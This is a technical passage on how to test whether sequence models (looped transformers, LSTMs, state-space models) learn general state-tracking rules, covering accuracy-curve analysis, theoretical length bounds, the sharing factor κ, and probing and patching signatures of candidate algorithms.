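Three of the four versions solved the task at trained lengths, but their scores on slightly longer inputs ranged from 0.3% to 90.6%. A tester who tried only the multi-token format would have concluded that looping does not help at all. Absolute codes seem to fail because they continue into unfamiliar values. When the researchers made the codes for swaps repeat with a period of two, so that the eleventh swap had the same code as the first, accuracy on 11–19 swaps recovered to 87.1%. Repeating the codes does not always work as well, however. In a looped model with six blocks, a period of two gave 99.0% but a period of five gave only 49.5%, and the researchers do not establish why.

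These scores don't show whether the model with absolute position codes learned a method tied to particular positions or a general rule that unfamiliar codes disrupt. The shape of the accuracy curve can sometimes help distinguish the two.

### Reading the shape of the curve

A model can apply the right rule at every step and still fail on long inputs, because each step is a chance to make a mistake. Liang and colleagues describe this with a survival formula. Let $h_k$ be the probability that the model makes its first error at step $k$, given that every earlier state was correct. The probability that all $K$ states are correct is then

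$$S_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1 - h_k)$$

This holds even if errors at different steps are related, because each $h_k$ is conditional on the earlier steps. If the error rate is the same value $h$ at every step, the product is $(1-h)^K$.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% | 0% |

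Because errors accumulate, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step fails on almost every 400-step input. Failure on these inputs is therefore not evidence against a shared rule.

The formula covers only runs with no errors, so it predicts the accuracy of final answers only if models rarely recover from an error. Liang and colleagues checked this in a looped transformer that follows a chain of relations from one entity to another. An intermediate state was wrong in 85 runs, and only one of those runs ended with the right answer. On compressible tasks, the formula can greatly underestimate accuracy because a later update may erase the mistake.

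If the error rate per step is constant, doubling the length squares the accuracy, so a model that scores 90% at 20 steps should score 81% at 40. The small looped model of Jung and colleagues scored 90.6% on 11–19 swaps, which implies an error rate of roughly 0.7% per swap. At that rate it should have scored about 82% on 30 swaps, but it scored 4.6% on 20–40 swaps. Its error rate was clearly not constant, and the larger looped model departs even further from a constant rate.

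The relation-following model shows the same pattern. It trained on chains of up to 11 relations and scored 100% at 11, 70.3% at 19 and 1.6% at 29. If the error rate per step had been the same at 29 as at 19, it would have scored 58%. In a separate sample at the longest length, the first error came on average at about the eighth pass, well within the number of steps the model had handled in training. The error rate therefore depends on the length of the whole input as well as on the number of steps already taken. Accuracy curves like these are compatible with a shared rule that becomes less reliable, but they do not show that the model learned one.

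Accuracy can also fall suddenly just past the trained lengths. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed-depth language model on sequences of up to 16 permutations of five objects and asked where one object ended up. The model was right 73% of the time at length 24 and 19% at length 32, where chance is 20%. A small, constant error per step could not take a model from solving the task at 16 steps to guessing at 32. Circuits specialised for particular lengths would explain the fall, and so would an associative scan that needs more rounds than the model can run.

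Another of their experiments shows that the starting weights can determine which curve appears. They trained a looped model on the 60 even permutations of five objects to output the state after $k$ moves at pass $k$. When they started from an ordinary pretrained language model, the trained model worked at 16 times the trained length, the longest they tested. When they started from a model that already solved the trained lengths in a single pass, accuracy collapsed at about 1.4 times the trained length. They conclude that this model kept its one-pass solution. The architecture and training targets were the same, so the length test detected a difference in what the models had learned.

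### How a general rule can fail the test

A model's accuracy can fall suddenly at unfamiliar positions even if it has learned a reusable rule. Wang and colleagues found an example in looped models trained on final answers alone, with the models' own answers to shortened inputs as targets for the earlier passes. After training on up to 32 moves, one model got 52.7% of arrangements right at 256 moves and none at 512. The researchers then trained it a little further on inputs of the same lengths as before, but multiplied the position numbers by a random factor of up to eight. Its accuracy rose to 99.9% at 256 moves and 99.7% at 512. At 512 moves, a second model went from 5.5% to 99.7%, a third from 1.2% to 65.5%, and a fourth only from 0.4% to 26.7%.

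The further training with stretched positions seems to have let the model use a rule it had already learned, rather than teaching it a new one. The same training did not help a fixed-depth model or a looped model that had learned without step-by-step targets. Both still performed at chance at three times the trained length. Anyone who sees a sudden fall in accuracy can repeat this check if they can continue training the model.

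Recurrent networks have no position codes, but their hidden states can drift. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained 13 kinds of recurrent network on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. Eleven of them, including the state-space models, are affine, meaning that for a given input, the new hidden state is the old one times a matrix, plus a constant. They proved that an affine network that tracks state exactly cannot correct its own drift.

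The proof is short. Take inputs that bring every state back to where it began, such as two ones in the parity task, and let $F$ be their combined effect on the hidden state. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the hidden states for "even" and "odd", then $F$ must leave both in place. But an affine map that leaves two points in place also leaves every point on the line through them in place:

$$F\big(c_1 + t(c_2 - c_1)\big) = c_1 + t(c_2 - c_1)$$

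If a network doesn't correct small errors in its hidden state, a state that has slipped a tenth of the way from "even" to "odd" stays there, and the next slip adds to it. The network works until the accumulated drift is comparable to the distance between the two states. If the drift per step is steady, halving it roughly doubles the input length the network can handle.

A nonlinear update can correct a drifting state, and the two nonlinear networks stayed above 90% accuracy at length 1,000 on all three tasks, including $S_3$. Results for the affine networks varied widely. One single-layer state-space model stayed accurate up to length 1,000 on parity but only up to 100 on $S_3$. Parity is an easy test here because each 1 only reverses the direction of an error, and with just two states the answer can stay right for a long time. These figures come from the best configuration and seed of each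 model, so they show what a design can achieve rather than how a typical run will perform.

Drift can leave accuracy nearly perfect for a long stretch and then bring it down quickly, even though the network uses one update throughout. To measure drift, Chung and colleagues grouped hidden states by the true state and divided the average spread within groups by the smallest distance between group centres. On $S_3$, the step at which this ratio first reached one half was closely correlated with the longest length the affine model could handle (r = 0.87 on logarithmic scales). A ratio that climbs steadily until accuracy collapses points to drift.

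For looped transformers, the wrong number of passes can also cause false failures. Wang and colleagues trained models for exactly one pass per move, and these gave the right answer at the right pass but lost it within a few more. Jung and colleagues found a case where extra passes helped. Accuracy on 20–40 swaps rose from 20.0% with one pass per swap to 29.4% with 25% more passes, and was 24.4% with three times as many. It is sensible to try several pass counts, but on examples separate from the test set, because choosing the best count on the test set inflates the score.

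Failures on longer inputs can also have task-specific causes. Long lists contain cases that are rare in short ones, which can make a sorting model fail even if its method is otherwise general. Long inputs can also push a recurrent network into hidden states it never reached in training.

### How a model can pass without tracking every step

Compressible tasks, which a model can solve while ignoring much of the input, are the main source of false positives. Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of looped transformer on the rule $s \to (s \cdot x + 1) \bmod m$ with five composite and three prime values of $m$. The first kind handled longer inputs for all five composite values but only one prime, 11. The second succeeded for four composite values and no primes. When the modulus is prime, a model can't ignore the early inputs. Some models that passed with composite values represented the correct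 intermediate states clearly only near the end, as expected if they were ignoring much of the input.

If the tester has to use a compressible task, they can calculate how many of the final inputs in each string are needed to determine the answer, and score the model only on strings where that number exceeds the training length. The model can't do well on those strings by reading only a final segment of a length it saw in training.

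Testing at lengths too close to the trained ones can make a model seem to have learned a step-by-step rule when it hasn't, which is the opposite of the mistake a very distant test can cause. A scan trained on inputs of up to 10 may work up to 16, so perfect accuracy at 12 or 15 would not distinguish it from a step-by-step rule. Partial success close to the trained range is even weaker evidence of such a rule. Jung and colleagues' 12-layer transformer got 38.1% of arrangements right on 11–19 swaps, far above chance, but none on 20–40.

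### How long the training inputs must be

A model might also fail on longer inputs because its training inputs were too short to rule out every wrong solution. Theorists have tried to work out how long training inputs need to be to do this. Their results apply to ordinary transformers without loops and assume a learner that fits its training inputs perfectly.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of hypothetical learners. Learner $n$ is given the correct output for every input up to length $n/2$. Among the transformers that accept up to $n$ tokens and match all those outputs, it picks one that is nearly as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity combines the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions.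 The transformer must also compute the same way wherever the input starts in its context.

Their theorem concerns tasks that one idealised transformer can solve at every length, using position only through codes that repeat with a fixed period and by detecting fixed offsets between nearby tokens. For such a task, there is some $N_0$ such that every learner in the series with $n > N_0$ is correct on inputs up to length $n$, twice the length it trained on. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one fails at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these failures, only correct algorithms remain.

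The researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language, to find out which tasks qualify. C-RASP programs can count the positions where a condition holds, add and subtract counts, and compare them. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s by comparing two counts. No C-RASP program solves parity, even with the permitted position information. None can track $S_3$ or $S_5$ either, because such a program would also solve parity if each 1 stood for a fixed swap and each 0 for no change.

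This matched what real transformers did. The researchers trained them on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 simple formal languages, used lengths 51–100 to choose the settings, and tested on lengths 101–150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that C-RASP has since become the standard tool for such guarantees, and also covers an extension for vocabularies that grow with length.

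The theorem offers no guarantee for state tracking, so an ordinary transformer's failure on long parity strings is unsurprising and is little evidence of which limited method it learned. The theorem doesn't rule out success either, since a transformer could still generalise from $n/2$ to $n$ on a task without a program. It also gives no value for $N_0$, so even for a task that qualifies, nobody can use it to decide whether 50 symbols are enough.

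Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, supplied the first numbers, for idealised transformers with one or two layers. They ask how long inputs must be so that two transformers that nearly agree on all of them also nearly agree at every greater length. For one layer with finite precision, a sufficient length is of the order of $2^{p/\gamma}$ or of a second term, whichever is larger. The second term is

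$$\left(\frac{L\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 |\Sigma|^6\, \Delta^7$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between different attention scores, $L$ a measure of the size of the weights, $\Delta$ the period of the position codes, $|\Sigma|$ the number of different tokens, $\tau$ the reach of the local position information and $\varepsilon$ the tolerated error. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the second term, and doubling $\Delta$ multiplies it by 128. The bound for two layers assumes unlimited precision and can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

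The proof shrinks a long string to a short one with nearly the same proportion of each token, so that each transformer produces nearly the same output for both strings. This works for averages and majorities but cannot work for parity, because two strings can have nearly the same proportion of ones and opposite parities.

Izzo and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as averaging the symbols at every $p$-th position. As the test inputs grew longer, the error levelled off, at a lower value when the training inputs were longer. These results support the direction of the theory but not its large exponents, which may come from the method of proof.

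*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no such formula can exist for C-RASP in general, even for programs with two layers. The learner in the paper knows an upper limit on the size of the correct program and sees every string up to some length. No algorithm can calculate from the size limit a length that is always enough. The proof turns any equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution. To tell that program from one that rejects everything, the learner must see a string that encodes a solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists.

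The result carries over to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention. It doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, which apply to more restricted transformers. If attention is rounded as well, a bound exists, but it is exponential in the transformer's size and precision. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with precision $p$ that accepts strings with at least $2^p$ *a*s. On strings with fewer than 65,536 *a*s, this transformer with $p = 16$ behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

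This is a worst case, and tasks like majority need much shorter inputs. But the example applies to testing as well as training. A tester who stopped at 60,000 symbols would find no difference between those two transformers. A perfect score on long inputs is therefore evidence only about the lengths tested, and claims about longer inputs have to rest on knowledge of how the model computes its answer.

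## Measuring whether training at one length helps at another

We can get some evidence about how a model computes its answers without testing it beyond the lengths it was trained on. If a model applies the same rule at every length, training on an example of length 5 should also help it at length 8, so learning many lengths together should take fewer examples than learning each one separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this reduction with the sharing factor, κ, which is their main evidence that transformers learn specialised circuits.

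### Finding the smallest sufficient training set

The method rests on a quantity called $N^*$, the smallest number of training examples from which a model can learn a task:

$$N^* = \min\Big\{N : \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\phi; D_N) \le \epsilon\Big\}$$

Here $D_N$ is a training set of $N$ examples, $\phi$ is one combination of learning rate and random seed from the grid $\Phi$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the model's loss (a measure of error) on held-out examples. The threshold $\epsilon$ is 10⁻⁴. The researchers call their search for $N^*$ "binary–geometric", and it works like this:

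1. Set aside 2,000 strings for validation, or 20% of all possible strings if that is fewer. Never take more than 20% of the strings of any one length.
2. Start with the largest possible training set. This is every remaining string or 16 million, whichever is smaller, because each run lasts at most 250,000 steps of 64 examples.
3. Train models with learning rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ and five seeds for each. The set is large enough if at least one of these 15 runs gets below the threshold.
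4. If the largest set fails, record the task as not learned. If it succeeds, keep dividing its size by 1,000 until a size fails.
5. Repeatedly try the midpoint between the largest size that failed and the smallest that succeeded, stopping after 20 sizes in all.

To calculate κ, the researchers replaced the loss threshold with perfect accuracy on the validation strings, and they report that the choice made no meaningful difference.

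### The sharing factor

The tester finds $N^*$ for each length from 2 to $L$, using a fresh model for each, and then for a single model that learns all of those lengths from an even mixture. The sharing factor is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N^*_n}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret a κ well above 1 as a sign that the model reuses a mechanism across lengths. A κ near 1 suggests a separate solution for each length. A κ below 1 suggests that the solutions interfere with one another, so that training a separate model for each length would take less data in total than training one model for all of them. Calculating κ for lengths 2 to 10 takes ten searches, or up to 3,000 training runs.

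The tasks were adding a sequence of numbers modulo $m$, for nine values of $m$ from 2 to 100, and composing permutations in $S_5$. $S_5$ is a useful second task because the order of the inputs matters, unlike in addition or parity. The models were a six-layer transformer, a single-layer LSTM and two state-space models, one dense and the other Mamba. The dense model multiplies its hidden state by a full matrix that depends on the input, so it can rearrange the states in any way in one step. Mamba is widely used and has more restricted updates. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained each model with outcome supervision, with chain of thought and with aligned chain of thought. They ran more than 200,000 experiments in all, but published κ only for addition modulo 5 and $S_5$, at lengths up to 10.

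### Results for addition modulo 5

With chain of thought, the transformer needs 33 examples to learn addition modulo 5 at length 5 alone and 30 at length 10 alone. If the other lengths need about as many, learning each of the nine lengths from 2 to 10 separately would take roughly 300 examples. Learning them together takes about 1,100, which makes κ about 0.27. The researchers report 0.28.

The LSTM does best with aligned chain of thought. It needs 95 examples when trained only on length 5, 70 when trained only on length 10, and 107 when trained on all nine lengths together. If the lengths in between need similar numbers, the separate models need around 700 examples in total, and κ is about 7.

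The table compares both cases with the other formats. All values of κ except the 0.28 are estimates from the published sample sizes. These estimates rely on interpolation for lengths 6 to 9 and on the assumption that lengths 2 to 4 need no more than the 20, 100 and 500 training strings that exist. The last column gives accuracy at length 20, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, for models trained on the largest available set of lengths 2 to 10.

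| Model and format | $N^*$, length 5 only | $N^*$, length 10 only | $N^*$, lengths 2–10 | κ | Accuracy at length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, outcome only | 1,100 | not learned | not learned | – | about 0 |
| Transformer, chain of thought | 33 | 30 | 1,100 | 0.28 | about 0 |
| Transformer, aligned | 528 | 3,900 | 14,500 | 0.8–0.9 | about 0 |
| LSTM, outcome only | 2,000 | 5,900 | 707 | over 30 | 0.93 |
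| LSTM, chain of thought | 1,600 | 10,300 | 28,400 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.01 |
| LSTM, aligned | 95 | 70 | 107 | about 7 | 1.00 |

The LSTM's advantage disappears with chain of thought, which strains its memory. The dense state-space model follows the LSTM's pattern. With aligned chain of thought, it needs fewer examples as the strings get longer: 24 for lengths up to 5, 17 for lengths up to 10 and 10 for lengths up to 20. A longer string contains more labelled transitions. For parity, the model learned lengths up to 30 from a single string.

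Mamba shared slightly more than the transformer in two formats, and both had a κ far below 1 with chain of thought. The researchers found the same patterns on $S_5$ and in transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, two families of language models that encode position differently from the main transformer.

### What a model that shares nothing would score

The reading of κ ≈ 1 as "no sharing" holds only if every length needs the same number of examples. When long inputs need more, an even mixture has to be large enough to include sufficient examples of the hardest length, and by then it contains more short examples than the model needs. If the mixture holds equal numbers of each length, a model that shares nothing will score

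$$\kappa_{\text{none}} \approx \frac{\text{mean of the } N^*_n}{\text{largest } N^*_n}$$

which is at most 1 and can be much lower.

The transformer with aligned chain of thought needs 3,900 strings to learn length 10 alone, but its joint training set of 14,500 contains only about 1,600 to 2,300 strings of that length, depending on what the sampler does when it runs out of short strings. If training on other lengths had not helped, the transformer would have needed at least 23,000 examples in total, and κ would have been 0.6 or less. The estimated κ of 0.8 to 0.9 is therefore evidence of some sharing between lengths, though far less than in the LSTM.

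The chain-of-thought result still holds after this correction. Each length needs about 30 examples, so a model that shares nothing between lengths should score close to 1, and 0.28 is well below that. Mixing lengths clearly makes the transformer's task harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity, but their results for a smaller transformer make this doubtful. On parity with chain of thought, a two-layer transformer needed 214 examples for lengths up to 10 and 1,100 for lengths up to 30, while the six-layer one needed 198 and 1,000. If capacity were scarce, the network with a third of the layers should have needed much more data.

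### High values and success on longer inputs

A very high κ can also mislead, because κ combines the reuse of a mechanism with the benefit of easier examples, and the method can't separate them. With outcome supervision, the LSTM needed 5,900 examples to learn length 10 alone but only 707 to learn lengths 2 to 10 together. Reusing a rule is only part of the explanation, since all 5,900 strings of length 10 illustrate the same rule. The rule seems easier to learn from short strings, because fewer hidden steps separate the inputs from the answer. In an extreme case, addition modulo 10, the dense state-space model needed 8.3 million strings of length 10 but only 2,200 strings when the lengths were mixed.

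Ebrahimi and colleagues report that models with κ well above 1 gave correct answers at twice the training length, while models with κ of 1 or less did not. The table fits this pattern, but the sample sizes they published for other settings include at least two exceptions.

One is the transformer with chain of thought on addition modulo 100. It needs at least 1,600 examples at each of the four lengths for which the researchers give figures (5, 10, 20 and 30). If that holds for every length from 5 to 30, the separate models need about 42,000 examples, compared with 19,100 for joint training. That puts κ above 2, yet the model's accuracy at length 60 was at chance. The other exception is the LSTM with outcome supervision, which learned parity at lengths 2 to 30 from 54 examples but failed at length 60. Lengths 20 and 30 alone would have cost 252 and 309 examples, so κ is over 10 even if the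 other 27 lengths cost nothing. (The run that failed was not the one that succeeded with 54 examples, so it could be a case of bad luck with the seed.)

There seems to be no clear case of a model with a low κ succeeding on longer inputs. A low κ therefore predicts failure on those inputs fairly well, and more reliably than a high κ predicts success.

The transformer's κ may be higher at modulus 100 than at modulus 5 because the addition table is larger. The table has 10,000 entries at modulus 100 and only 25 at modulus 5, and every length needs the same table. A transformer that reused the table but had to learn separately how to handle each length would have a low κ when the table is small and a higher one when it is large. This matches the figures, though other explanations are possible.

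### Training on the shortest strings first

The same experiments include a more direct measure of transfer between lengths, though the paper discusses it less than κ. In one set of runs, the training set was filled with every available string of length 2, then every string of length 3, and so on until it reached the required size. The model still had to pass validation at all lengths up to the maximum.

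For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 5, there are 620 training strings of lengths 2 to 4. The transformer with chain of thought needed 647 examples, so it succeeded only after seeing 27 strings of length 5. It needed 33 when trained on that length alone, so the 620 shorter strings reduced the number of length-5 examples it needed by only about six. Similarly, for parity with lengths up to 10, the transformer needed 824 examples, of which about 820 were shorter than 10. With lengths up to 20, it needed about a million because roughly that many shorter strings come first.

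With aligned chain of thought, by contrast, the dense state-space model learned addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 30 from 25 examples of at most three numbers each. Modulo 10 took 101 examples for lengths up to 20, and modulo 15 took 225. These counts are almost exactly $m^2$, the number of entries in the transition table for addition modulo $m$. I would expect this from a network that learns the table and then applies it at every step, and I think it is stronger evidence of a transition operator than a high κ.

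The transformer's result is harder to interpret because its design follows GPT-2, which learns its absolute position codes during training. The codes for the last positions stay random until a string of the maximum length appears in training. Even a transformer with a general rule could therefore need to train on a few of the longest strings. Repeating the experiment with randomly shifted positions would show how much of the failure comes from the position codes.

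### The cost of finding the next input

A low κ with chain of thought could also come from how the format arranges the inputs. To write each state, the model uses the previous state, which is the last token it wrote, and the next input, which is always $n$ tokens back in a string of $n$ inputs. If every training string has length 10, the model can learn to look back ten tokens, but if lengths vary from 2 to 10, it has to work out $n$ first. It could learn a single update rule along with nine ways of finding the next input, and its κ would still be low.

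Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, found that transformers do have this difficulty. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on parity strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60. With ordinary chain of thought, the models did little better on longer strings than they did with no intermediate states. When the researchers interleaved the bits and the states, so that the next bit and the current state were always the last two tokens, accuracy was perfect up to 60 bits. Both formats used the same update and differed only in the position of the bits.

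They also kept the original order but put a random word before each bit and the same word before the corresponding state. A model could then find the next bit by looking for the matching word, and accuracy was again perfect up to 60 bits. The method failed when the words in the two halves did not match, and also when the same filler symbol was used throughout. In the ordinary format, a map of which inputs influenced each output showed that the model located the right bit for the first twenty outputs but not from the twenty-first on.

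These experiments are about length generalisation, and applying them to κ is an inference that neither paper makes. Two experiments could test it:

- Calculate κ again with inputs and states interleaved. If it rises well above 1, the transformer can share an update rule across lengths once it no longer has to search for its inputs. If it stays near 0.3, the update itself is probably specialised.
- Calculate κ for a task in which the model simply copies its inputs after reading them. This requires the same search and no update. If copying also gives a κ of about 0.3, then the low value for addition is no evidence of separate update rules.

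The copying experiment is the more useful of the two because interleaving may lead the transformer to learn a rule it would not have learned in the original format.

Searching for inputs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training jointly on lengths 2 to 10 requires about 180 more examples than training on length 10 alone at modulus 2, and about 11,000 more at modulus 100. The position of the next input does not depend on the modulus, so a fixed number of extra examples for learning where to look cannot explain that growth. But learning to look up 100 different symbols may take more data than learning to look up two, and the copying experiment would measure this as well. The objection does not apply to aligned chain of thought, which requires no such search.

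### Why κ cannot describe a finished model

κ describes a design and a training procedure. Someone who has only a trained model cannot calculate it, because the calculation starts by training hundreds or thousands of new ones. It can support a statement such as "six-layer transformers trained this way tend to share little between lengths", but the model in question could be an exception.

Taking the best of 15 runs makes this problem worse. $N^*$ is the size at which at least one run succeeded, so the other 14 may have learned nothing or learned the task by another method. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) found large gaps between the best and median runs. They trained each model with five seeds and tested it on inputs up to twice the training length. In one counting task, a two-layer transformer's best run scored 78.7% on the longer inputs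 and its median run scored 2.0%. With a different position code and four layers, the best run scored 83.8% and the median 30.7%. A tester who calculates κ should also report how many of the 15 runs succeeded at each size.

The search adds noise because it assumes that if one training set size is sufficient, every larger size is too. Some published figures seem inconsistent with this assumption. With chain of thought and lengths up to 10, the LSTM needed 544,400 examples for addition modulo 10 but only 67,000 for addition modulo 15, which ought to be harder. An error of that size in the joint requirement would change κ by a factor of eight. The gap between 0.28 and 7 is probably too large for this kind of error to explain in most cases, especially as the pattern recurs across tasks and model designs, but a difference between 0.8 and 1.3 means little. No independent group appears to have recalculated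 κ.

### Evidence from counting

Chang and Bisk tested whether a model that has learned to count to 50 can continue to 100. Counting has a very simple transition rule, adding one for each item. They wanted the model to see the number words up to 100 without ever seeing more than 50 items, so that unfamiliar words could not explain a failure. When they taught it to recite the numbers in order, its accuracy on counts from 51 to 100 was still 0%. They had more success when each sequence started from a given number, so that the model might count 20 items from 60 to 80.

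LSTMs scored 100% on the longer sequences in that version and in every other version of the task. In that version, a four-layer transformer with rotary position codes, which represent the distance between tokens, reached 98.9%, but it failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training. Four-layer transformers with other position codes or none reached between 46% and 84%. Newer recurrent designs, which give up some flexibility in their updates so that training can run in parallel, were less reliable than LSTMs. On counting modulo 10, Mamba scored between 11% and 17% on longer sequences, about the same as guessing.

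Transformers with absolute position codes, however, were perfect at counting modulo 10. They probably did this without counting. All the items in a sequence are identical, so a model can subtract the first item's position from the current position and take the remainder. Chang and Bisk found that the hidden states of these transformers clustered by position modulo 10, as this method requires. Position numbers started from a random value in training, so the model had already seen the codes it needed for longer sequences.

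Such a model uses the same rule at every length and would presumably have a high κ, but it never updates a count from one item to the next. An associative scan could also produce a high κ for the same reason, up to its depth limit. A high sharing factor is therefore evidence that a model has learned something general, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned a transition operator.

### Other ways to measure transfer

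κ counts a string of two numbers and a string of ten as one example each, which may not be a fair comparison. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the number and length of training strings trade off for an idealised transformer. In their analysis, a training string is informative only if it is long enough to show the behaviour that matters on long inputs. Suppose that this takes 15 particular events, each with a chance of one half at every symbol. A string of 15 symbols contains them all about once in 33,000 cases, and a string of 30 symbols contains them more than half the time. Doubling the length then does as much as multiplying the number of strings by nearly 19,000.

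Their theorems cover fixed-precision transformers without position codes, which can only compute tasks in which the state never returns to an earlier value. This excludes parity and modular addition. Even so, the general point applies to κ, since the number of examples needed can vary greatly with length for reasons unrelated to specialised circuits. It is therefore worth reporting the number of training tokens as well as examples.

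Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, measured transfer differently, by training a transformer on one task with short inputs and a related task with longer inputs at the same time. In one experiment, they trained a model to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two parts of addition, summing digits without carrying and marking where carries occur, on numbers of up to 32 digits. A model trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but the best runs that included the related tasks could add numbers of about 32 digits. The researchers found similar effects in copying text and solving mazes.

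The "generalization gap" measures transfer as the average difference in accuracy, across test lengths, between a task trained on short inputs and one trained on longer inputs. A gap of zero means that the model handles the short task at the same lengths as the long one. Transfer was strongest when the two tasks' training lengths were within a factor of two.

Their control experiment tested whether the related task helped only by training the position codes for longer inputs. The model practised copying the first of two long numbers instead, in the same format as addition. This exposed it to the same positions but did not help it add longer numbers. The transfer therefore came from something the tasks had in common, and the researchers found that it coincided with both tasks using the same attention heads. Transformers can evidently reuse parts of a computation at lengths where they have never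 practised the task itself. However, results differed considerably between seeds, and accuracy on numbers of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training.

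## Telling algorithms apart by ablation, probing and patching

Several algorithms can produce a high sharing factor or good accuracy on longer inputs, so the next step is to look inside the trained model. Researchers can remove part of the network and see what fails (ablation), train a classifier to read the state from the activations (probing), or copy activations from one run into another (patching). These methods always produce some pattern, and it is easy to explain it afterwards. To guard against this, Li and colleagues first derived the pattern that each candidate algorithm should produce, which they call its signature, and then compared these predictions with the patterns found in trained models.

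### What patching should show

Their main test is prefix patching. It uses two inputs that differ only in their first permutation and have different answers. One is called clean and the other corrupted. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input but, at one chosen layer, overwrites the activations at the first $t$ positions with those from the clean run. The score measures how far the output moves towards the clean answer:

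$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

Since the inputs differ only at the first position, a patch works only if it covers the place that information about the first permutation has reached by that layer. With eight permutations, the candidate algorithms move this information as follows:

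- The sequential algorithm passes the state one position to the right in each layer. After layer 3 the state has reached position 4, so patching the first four positions restores the clean answer and patching three does nothing.
- In a scan, position 4 holds the product of the first four permutations after layer 2, and position 8 reads it in layer 3. The necessary prefix doubles with each layer.
- In a constant-depth parallel algorithm, the last position gathers everything at once. Until then, patching the first position is enough. Afterwards, only a patch that includes the last position works.

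The table gives the shortest prefix that restores the clean answer, assuming that the parallel algorithm needs just one layer.

| Patch applied after layer | Sequential | Scan | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

On a grid of positions by layers, the sequential algorithm produces a triangle, the parallel algorithm an L shape, and the scan a curve that widens exponentially.

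Very short inputs are a poor choice for this test, because the sequential algorithm and the scan differ by only one position after layer 2. A power-of-two length also helps, because the doubling is otherwise irregular. With 100 permutations, for example, a scan that reads from fixed distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on would keep the first permutation's contribution at position 4 from layer 2 to layer 5, then move it to position 36 and finally to position 100.

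### What probes should show

The algorithms also differ in how many positions a probe should find the correct state at after each layer. Suppose a model has to give the state at each of 100 positions. After six layers, the sequential algorithm has computed the correct state at 7 positions and a scan has computed it at 64. A parallel algorithm has the correct state at every position as soon as it finishes, however long the input is.

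Li and colleagues also probed for the parity of the state, meaning whether an odd or even number of swaps would produce it. This probe helps detect the mixed algorithm, which they call the parity-associative algorithm. It counts odd permutations to rule out half the possible answers, then uses a scan to choose among the rest. In a model that uses this algorithm, a parity probe should reach full accuracy within a few layers, while the state probe's accuracy should grow exponentially with depth.

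Patching also distinguishes the mixed algorithm. If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, only the part computed by the scan differs, and the necessary prefix doubles as before. If the parities differ, the parity reaches the last position early. After that, patching a shorter prefix can restore the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong. Averaged over both kinds of pair, patching is about half effective in an intermediate region.

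### Permutations in Pythia and GPT-2

For each of $S_3$ and $S_5$, the researchers generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, using 90% for training and the rest for analysis. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to output the state after every permutation in a single pass, which is the aligned chain-of-thought format. Most of the detailed analysis used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text.

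On both tasks, each trained model matched either the signature of a scan or that of the parity-associative algorithm. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a model. The patterns varied little across 200 pairs of $S_3$ inputs, and the accuracy of probes trained on ten different subsets of the data had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 percentage points.

Other measurements support the grouping. In models with the parity-associative signature, some early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, as they should if the network counts them. The researchers scored each head by the share of input lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score on $S_3$ was 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in a scan model; on $S_5$, the highest scores were 83.6% and 5.9%. In the $S_3$ models with the parity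 shortcut, a probe in an early layer gave the right state a probability of about one third, as expected if the model had narrowed the six states to the three with the right parity.

They found no sign of a step-by-step algorithm or a fully parallel one. The absence of the step-by-step algorithm is unsurprising, since a 12-layer model that performs one transition per layer can't process 100 permutations. The absence of the parallel one is more informative, because a constant-depth solution exists for $S_3$. The models computed only its easiest part, the parity, in parallel and used a scan for the rest.

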